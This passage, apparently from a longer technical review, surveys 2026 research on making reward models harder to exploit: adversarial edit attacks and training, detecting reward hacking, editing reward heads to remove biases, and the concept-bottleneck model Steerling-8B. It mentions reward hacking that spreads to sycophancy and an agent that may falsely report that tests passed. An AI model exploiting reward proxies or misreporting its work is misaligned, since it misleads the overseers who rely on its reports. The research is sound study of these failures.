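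*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares four kinds of attack on reward models. Three edit a response that people rejected until it outscores the one they preferred. The edits are simple changes to letters and words, token swaps guided by the model's gradients, or plausible replacements suggested by a language model. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeds if that response's score rises.

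During training, the researchers penalised the reward model whenever an altered text scored higher than the original. They also tried projected gradient descent (PGD) on the embeddings. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and the average accuracy on two sets of unaltered comparisons. The combined method uses the other four.

| Adversarial training | Letters and words | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
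|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Letters and words | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

The success rates are high partly because an attack could make up to 512 rounds of edits. Combined training raised the average number of edits needed from 94 to 272 for gradient-guided swaps, and from 49 to 83 for language-model swaps. None of these methods reduced accuracy by more than half a percentage point, unlike adversarial training on images.

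Training on simple typos and word changes gave more protection against all four attacks than PGD on embeddings, the closest counterpart to adversarial training on pixels. Robustness to one kind of change transferred unevenly to others. For example, stronger PGD training did not make reward models more robust to inserted sentences. No limit covers all the ways of rewriting a bad answer in the way that a pixel limit covers every change below a certain size.

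The edits may also change the correct judgement. A few typos will not turn a bad answer into a good one, but hundreds of plausible word replacements might correct a mistake. Some of the successful language-model swaps may therefore have really improved the answer.

Tamber and colleagues also trained language models on the combined reward model. These drifted less from their original behaviour than models trained on the ordinary reward. Another AI system, Gemini 3 Flash, compared their answers to new prompts. It chose answers from the models trained on the medium-strength version of the combined reward in about 46% of comparisons, and answers from those trained on the ordinary reward in 40–43%. The difference is small but statistically significant, although an AI judge may make some of the same mistakes as the reward model.

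Both studies examined the language models trained on the rewards, as well as the reward models' accuracy. Such training is a demanding test because a language model will find many responses that were not in the reward model's training data. But neither study created situations in which a known proxy leads to one behaviour and the intended goal to another. The results therefore show that the rewards became harder to exploit, but not which goal the language models had learned.

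Other researchers try to detect exploitation instead of preventing it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor to use the reward model's internal activity to recognise exploitative responses. They found that a language model trained to exploit a reward for code also became more sycophantic, although its training had not rewarded sycophancy.

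### Editing a finished reward model

A third approach removes features without retraining. Many reward models compute their score as r = w·h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, and w is a list of weights called the reward head. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit w as follows:

1. For each kind of flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats, take pairs of good and flawed responses that are otherwise similar. Keep the pairs for which the reward model prefers the flawed response.
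2. Subtract the good response's h from the flawed one's and average the differences. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw.
3. Replace w with w − α·Pw, where Pw is the part of w that lies along these directions.

Setting α = 1 reduces a model's weight on one such direction to zero, and a larger α reverses its sign. For example, α = 1.25 changes a weight of 1 to −0.25. The researchers chose α separately for each of eight reward models, and every value was between 1.10 and 2.50, so each model went from rewarding the feature to penalising it.

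The researchers tested the models on held-out pairs, about half of which concerned law, policy and compliance. They report that the models chose the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted flaws, a gain 13.7 points larger than fine-tuning produced, though the results they list for individual models imply an average gain of about 24 points. On other flaws, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points.

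*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) removes a direction from h instead of w. For a model that computes w·h, this has the same effect as setting α to 1. Removing the direction reduced biases related to a response's length, its position among the options and its expressions of uncertainty. It did not work well for sycophancy or for favoring particular language models' writing styles, which seem to involve more than one direction.

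Fein and colleagues also found that correcting a bias can create the opposite bias. Developers had trained several recent reward models not to favour long answers, and some penalised length so much that they scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Setting α above 1 could cause similar problems, because confident or polished writing is often correct.

Unlike a concept bottleneck, these edits keep every feature unless people target it. They can remove a pattern like C in the coin game only after somebody finds examples in which it misleads the model. People also can't fully interpret the edited directions. Part of each direction reflected general features of style, but removing that part alone did not help on average.

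Liu and colleagues measured only which response each reward model preferred and did not train language models on the edited rewards. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) did train language models, using a related method. It identifies neurons that respond strongly to five known biases and replaces their activity with its median value. Language models trained on the corrected preferences became more truthful. This is evidence that removing known proxies from a reward can improve the model that learns from it, but the study did not test whether that model would pursue the same goal in unfamiliar situations.

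## Can a concept bottleneck scale to large language models?

Ten concepts may be enough for a reward model, which only has to score text, but a language model has to write text on any subject and needs far more. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is a language model with about 8 billion adjustable weights and 33,732 named concepts. Its developers later published the full design and results in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

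### Three parts of one sum

For each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers h, which has 4,096 entries in Steerling-8B. It then gives every possible token y a score, h·W_y, where W_y is that token's list of weights. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to write the token. Steerling-8B fills in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, but it scores tokens the same way.

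Before the scoring step, the model splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the contribution of the known concepts, which have names. It is the sum of k_i·K_i over these concepts, where k_i is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that concept i is present, and K_i is a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns for that concept.
- û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels.
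- ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û.

Because scoring is linear, each token's score is also a sum of three parts:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Suppose the concept "knee arthritis" has a value of 0.8, and K_i·W_y is 3 for the token "cartilage". The concept then adds 2.4 to that token's score. If the other concepts and the remainder add 1.6, the score is 4.0, and setting "knee arthritis" to zero would lower it to 1.6. This arithmetic is exact, which is the design's main attraction.

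Training adds three penalties to the usual one for predicting the wrong token. The first penalizes concept values that don't match the labels. A label marks only whether a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its values for the individual tokens into 1 − (1 − k at token 1)·(1 − k at token 2)·…, the probability that at least one token expresses the concept. Two tokens with values of 0.5 give 0.75. The second penalty trains û to reproduce the part of h that the correct named concepts don't capture, and the third discourages û from repeating what k̂ already contains.

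Early in training, the developers fed the true concept labels into the sum, much as Koh and colleagues did in independent training. They gradually replaced these with the model's own estimates, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use. Training can then lower the loss by putting extra information into the estimates, so leakage becomes possible again.

### Where the concepts came from

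The list of 33,732 concepts was too long to write by hand, so the developers had a language model describe 44 million short passages with free-form tags, which produced about 14 million different tags. An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, and a language model discarded the incoherent ones, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used the finished list to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

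The 33,732 concepts cover many subjects, although *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes them all as medical. According to the developers' figures, 38% of the concepts belong to science, 15% to technology, 15% to the social sciences and only 8%, or about 2,700, to medicine. The training data were general too. Web pages, and questions and answers generated from them, made up about 84% of the first 1.2 trillion tokens, and a further 150 billion tokens contained more mathematics and code.

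The developers also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they showed participants the words most strongly associated with it, without its name. Participants found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In a second test, on 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names above names that other participants had written (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). The names seem to describe the word lists well, but some lists don't form a coherent concept.

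### Performance and scale

The table shows average benchmark scores that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size. Base models have learned only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models have also learned to answer requests.

| Model | Base, seven tests | Instruction-tuned, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
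| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below their average, and the instruction-tuned version about 12 points below. The other models are also older, released between 2023 and 2025, so the comparison shows that the design works at this size but not that it would work in a leading model.

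The table also doesn't show how much the concepts reduce performance, because the developers did not train an ordinary 8-billion-weight model on the same data. They compared smaller models with and without concepts, and concluded that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had earlier called this a "fixed tax". Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computing as the largest of the newer comparison runs, so the claim about large models is an extrapolation.

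The developers also make a stronger claim, that models become more interpretable as they grow. In their small models, four measures improved as computing power increased. The table compares the values predicted from this trend for Steerling-8B with the actual values.

| Measure | Predicted | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
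| Overlap between k̂ and û (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of scores from concepts | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept names and the tokens they favour (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The base model's overlap was lower than predicted, but a second formula that fitted the small models better had predicted 0.62. Instruction tuning then almost doubled the overlap. More training did not steadily improve the measures either. The match between names and tokens peaked in the first third of the main training run, and the overlap rose sharply in the last third. Ismail and colleagues had found that concept detection, which they measured differently, stayed flat as models grew.

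None of the four measures tests for leakage within a named concept. For example, a value for "sports" could also encode the writer's gender and still favour sporting words. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that larger models continued to use their concepts in these experiments.

### How much passes through the named concepts?

The share of scores from concepts, 87.6% in the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, is

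(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over predictions. It counts named and discovered concepts together. If the named ones contributed 1 point to a score, the discovered ones 8 and the remainder 1, the share would be 90%, and it would still be 90% if the first two figures were the other way round. We therefore can't tell from it how much of a prediction depends on concepts that people chose.

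The measure also counts contributions that cancel out. Suppose k̂ adds 5 to a token's score, û subtracts 5 and ε adds 1.4. The share from concepts is 10/11.4, or about 88%, even though their contributions cancel and the final score of 1.4 equals the remainder's contribution.

Removing the remainder is a more direct test, but the results are mixed. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports that dropping the remainder from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without it from the start did much worse. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing gives 25%. The developers kept the remainder, although the design that Ismail and colleagues had described a few months earlier left it out.

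Because of this decision, Steerling-8B's hypothesis class still contains every rule that the same network could represent without concepts. Since ε is whatever the concepts leave out, the three parts always add up to exactly h, and the scoring step receives the same numbers as it would in an ordinary model. The penalties make some rules less likely to emerge from training but exclude none. If the coin game's agent had this design, all 64 objectives would still be available to it, because the faint pattern C could pass through ε.

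Removing ε would restrict the model, but only weakly. To save memory, the developers let û vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, but that is still ample room for a pattern like C. The penalty on û also rewards it for carrying whatever the named concepts miss, which benign leakage requires too. People did not choose the discovered concepts, though they can inspect them and try to name them afterwards.

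To be a concept bottleneck in the original sense, the model would have to use only k̂. The finished model uses at most 32 named concepts at a time, which limits how much information they can leak, but their values are still soft. A useful experiment would be to switch off both û and ε and measure how much worse the model writes. This would show how much of its ability depends on features that nobody chose.

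### Can people steer the model with its concepts?

If predictions depend on named concepts, changing a concept should change what the model writes. The developers tested this by adding a concept's K_i to the model's internal activity in several layers. A language model then rated each resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

Before the model was trained to respond to steering, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the developers pushed them. Steering expressed concepts slightly better than naming them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). After further training, which included steering, the scores for steered text rose to 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for text quality. The combined score was then 1.148, about the same as the 1.156 for prompting on the earlier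 version. An exact formula for each token's score therefore did not give people better control than ordinary instructions.

Basu and colleagues tried to use the concepts to correct mistakes. They gave the base model 400 patient descriptions to classify by whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Doctors had identified hazards in 144 of them. The model flagged 51 of these (35%), but also 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), so it barely distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones.

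The researchers focused on 132 hazards in cases that a doctor had written. The model had detected 47 of these hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers selected 20 concepts and overwrote their values while the model wrote its answer. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
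| Selected concepts set to a high value typical of detected hazards | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that changing the selected concepts did no better than random disturbance. They suggest that the concepts hardly affect the output, because 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01. But most values should be near zero, because the model is designed to use only 32 of its 33,732 concepts for each patient. The other 0.08% comes to about 27 concepts per patient.

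The result for random concepts suggests a different explanation. The average concept value was only about 0.0001, so setting 20 random concepts to zero should change almost nothing, yet 55 of the 132 answers flipped. The model's original answers involved random sampling, so they may vary from run to run. If the model had a 36% chance of flagging any given hazard and answered independently each time, repeating the test with no change would correct about 30 of the missed hazards and lose about 30 of the correct detections, which is close to what happened with the random concepts. The experiment had no such repeat run, so its figures can't separate the effect of steering from chance.

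The choice of concepts also limits what the study can show. The researchers picked the concepts whose average values differed most, in either direction, between detected and missed hazards, rather than choosing them by name, as a doctor might choose "drug interactions". Even for these concepts, the averages were almost identical (0.053 and 0.051), so many of the concepts may have had nothing to do with the mistakes. The researchers also overwrote concept values directly, whereas the model's developers had trained it to respond to changes in earlier layers.

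The study therefore shows that Steerling-8B's named concepts did not give the researchers a working way to correct errors, but not that the concepts have no effect. The researchers had more success in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model without named concepts, using a direction that nobody had given a human meaning in advance. They computed it from the difference between detected and missed hazards. At its strongest setting, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections.

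### Adding named concepts to a finished model

Training a model like Steerling-8B requires concept labels for more than a trillion tokens. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, from December 2025, starts instead from a trained model and the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in it. These patterns lacked many of the concepts that users wanted, so the method replaces the less useful patterns with a set of named concepts.

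The result resembles Steerling-8B's mixture of known and discovered concepts, except that people name the features after the model has learned them. The method therefore takes less compute, but it can't influence which features the model learns. The missing concepts also suggest that someone who looks for a goal in a list of discovered patterns could miss it even if the model has it, because the autoencoder may have overlooked the goal or split it among several patterns.

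### What a vocabulary for goals would need

Steerling-8B's concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. Besides some 33,600 topics, the list has about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 that the developers consider relevant to alignment. Restricting goals would require concepts for outcomes, such as "the patient recovers", and for motives, such as "wants the user to believe something false". Topics are a poor substitute for either, because the topic "deception" would cover an essay that condemns fraud but could miss a fraudulent invoice, which may contain no words connected with deception.

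The position of the concepts in the network also matters. In Steerling-8B, they come after all 32 layers of the main network, just before it scores the tokens, so those layers can compute with any features. A model could compare several plans there and choose one for a reason that none of its concepts describes, while its named concepts correctly indicate that the next sentence is about cooking.

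Labels for motives would be hard to obtain. The model that labelled Steerling-8B's training text saw one short passage at a time. If an AI agent writes "all the tests passed", that sentence alone doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests, misread the results or lied. A labeller would need a record of what the agent did and some evidence of what it knew. Outcomes are easier to label when they can be measured. For example, the designers of the coin game could record whether the agent had touched the coin. But some outcomes take years to appear, and people would still have to work out which outcomes are ends and which are only means.

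Even careful labels can fail when the model has information that the labellers lack. Suppose doctors label the concept "the patient recovered" from hospital records. A model could learn that concept or "the records show that the patient recovered". The two differ only when the records are wrong, and if the doctors don't notice the error, the second concept fits their labels better. This is the same ambiguity as in the earlier example of an agent that may learn to predict either the correct label or the one its engineer would give.

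In the coin game, people could resolve such an ambiguity by building a level that separated the coin from the wall. Here they would need cases in which they know the records are wrong. They can create some, for instance by falsifying a record on purpose, but the model might learn to recognise errors that people can discover and still follow the records everywhere else. The concept would have the same name on the list whether the model had learned to predict the patient's recovery or what was recorded, so a person who read "the patient recovered: 0.97" could not tell which it was.

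A fixed vocabulary also contains only ideas that people already write about. If a capable model found a new way to achieve an outcome, or a new kind of outcome, the nearest existing word might cover both harmless and harmful versions of it. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future concept lists could grow, that users could extend them, and that developers could reward models for the concepts they use to make decisions. They have not yet tried such rewards, since Steerling-8B's training ends with imitating example answers. Rewarding a model for its reported concepts would also favor reports that look good, whether or not they still matched what the concepts were named after.
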